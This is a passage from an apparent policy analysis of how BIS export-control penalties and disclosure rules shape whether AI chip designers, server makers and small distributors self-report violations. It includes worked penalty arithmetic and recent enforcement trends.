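That credit is worth little in advance. Suppose a tip would save the designer $2.5 million in a later case, the chance of such a case is one in ten, and the chance that OEE acts on the tip is one in three. The tip is then worth about $83,000, less than the profit on many server orders. A large designer may have better reasons to report, such as staying on good terms with the officials who decide its licence applications.

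#### A server maker

The server maker has a stronger case for disclosure. It deals directly with the customer, so it is more likely to have ignored a warning or shipped again after one, which gives it more to lose if BIS finds the violation. It also has more people who could reveal the violation, since its sales, support and warehouse staff may know what happened. A server maker with substantial exports also has more reason to fear a denial order.

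#### A small distributor with one main buyer

For a small distributor, the fines in the table may be larger than everything it owns. Kaplow and Shavell assume that a penalty cannot exceed an offender's wealth. If a distributor has $3 million, a $20 million fine would bankrupt it even if halved, so the reduction gives it no reason to disclose. OEE can reduce a fine further or defer payment, but the distributor cannot be sure beforehand that it will. To obey the law, the distributor must also give up its main buyer.

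The answer changes if the distributor sent many small shipments. Suppose it made 20 sales of $20,000 each. If it disclosed the violations and they were not egregious, the maximum total penalty would be $200,000. If silence made them egregious, the maximum would be about $7.5 million, because the statutory maximum is $374,474 per violation. Even if the distributor could pay only $3 million, it should disclose if it thinks the chance of detection is more than about 7 percent.

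Small sales can lead to large penalties. In the Coastal PVA case, Kharon put Coastal's penalty at more than $1.5 million, nearly four times the value of the goods. The owner of a small firm may also face prison if he arranged the sales himself and knew they were unlawful. Disclosure does not remove that risk, so he may be reluctant to report the sales even when reporting would benefit the firm.

### What Nvidia and Super Micro have done

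Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, although Huang later said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. The two are consistent, because a seller can drop a customer over doubts that fall short of knowledge.

Nvidia's approach also carries little legal risk for a seller that has committed no violation. The seller stops selling to a customer it doubts, without declaring that chips already delivered are unlawful to service. But if every supplier did this and none told OEE what had raised its doubts, investigators would have to find the same evidence themselves.

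Nvidia's plan to make foreign AI cloud companies use its tracking software goes further, because Nvidia would be choosing to learn more about its customers. It announced the plan while Congress was considering a bill that would mandate location checks, so it may have been preparing for a requirement it expected.

Kessler cited the indictment over Super Micro's servers as one of BIS's main achievements of the past year. If the unproven charges against the company's co-founder are true, he had a strong personal reason to prevent a disclosure, and a better penalty discount for the company would not have changed that.

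### Whether tougher penalties bring out more reports

Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations have argued that penalties were too low to change companies' behaviour. Early in his term, Axelrod said they "must be high enough to both punish and deter", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures to Incentivize Export Compliance Under Consideration*. Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised much larger fines in March 2025. Total civil and criminal penalties then rose from $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. By July 2026, BIS had imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025.

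Axelrod believed that this approach also encouraged disclosure. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*, he said that significant disclosures had risen by nearly 70 percent between the 18 months before BIS announced its policy changes and the 18 months after. He attributed the increase to both greater attention to enforcement and the changes to disclosure policy. The longer period makes this better evidence than the 12-month comparison BIS published in September 2024, but companies also faced many new controls in those years, so they may have had more violations to disclose.

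The argument against tougher penalties is about their effect on companies that disclose. Troutman Pepper Locke recalls that BIS officials used to assure companies, in public and in private, that fines after disclosure were rare. Many of the senior officials who might have given those assurances have left, and Exyte and Bosch have since paid fines of about half the value of the sales in question or slightly more. Lawyers who used to tell clients to expect a warning letter now have to mention these cases.

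BIS also has a political reason to fine companies that disclose. Lutnick told House appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). A company that discloses provides much of the evidence against itself, so BIS can fine it with relatively little work. If Congress judges BIS by the money it collects, officials may be tempted to seek more from these companies, even though that could discourage others from disclosing.

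#### Less help from officials

Larger fines have come with less guidance. CSIS reported in September 2026 that official training and outreach had slowed, and Powers (2026) wrote in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department was engaging less with industry while emphasising enforcement. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* criticises BIS's latest budget request for adding enforcement but not guidance.

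Guidance affects disclosure because a company cannot report a violation it does not recognise. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason people fail to report, along with underestimating the penalty or the odds of detection. Coastal did not know its sales were illegal, so a larger discount would not have prompted it to disclose them. Better guidance might have prevented the sales. On the panel Kharon covered, Axelrod said he "would much rather" help companies comply, because by the time BIS brings a case, the harm to national security has already happened.

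#### Who pays the larger penalty

Both sides of this dispute can be right because they are talking about different penalties. Disclosure becomes more attractive if BIS raises the penalty for violations that companies don't disclose, and less attractive if it raises the penalty for those they do. If it doubles both, the break-even odds do not change. Larger fines make review costs matter less, which slightly favours disclosure, but they may also make managers more nervous about starting a process they cannot stop.

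That nervousness points to a weakness in BIS's present approach. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, cautious people report because they would rather pay a known sum than run a risk. But BIS has abolished its fixed discounts, so a company that discloses also faces an uncertain penalty. It is too early to tell whether companies have begun to disclose less, because Axelrod's figures predate the recent fines and most of the decline in outreach, and BIS's figures for fiscal year 2025 do not include a count of disclosures.

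### What higher maximum fines would change

The bill to raise the maximum civil penalty to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value would make not disclosing more costly for some sellers. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) presents the increase as a way to ensure "real, not symbolic, consequences". Similarly, Fisher-Owens, the export controls lawyer, said the Applied Materials penalty reflected a perception that big companies pay little attention to small fines.

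If BIS kept its present guidelines, the effect on disclosure would depend on the case. A seller whose $10 million violation would be treated as egregious only if it stayed silent would face a penalty of $5 million if it disclosed and $40 million if it was caught without disclosing. The break-even odds of being caught would fall from 25 to 12.5 percent, which would give the seller a strong reason to come forward.

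The bill would give the server maker no such incentive to disclose, because it would double both of the company's penalty ceilings and leave the break-even odds at 50 percent. If the company's own emails were what made the case egregious, the bill would make disclosure worse than being caught, with a ceiling of $20 million if the company handed over the emails and $10 million if BIS found only the shipment.

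BIS could fix much of this by changing its guidelines when the maximum rises. If it capped the penalty for a disclosed, egregious case at a quarter of the new maximum instead of half, the server maker would still face $10 million after disclosure. If the company stayed silent and BIS found the emails too, it could face $40 million, and the break-even odds would fall to 25 percent.
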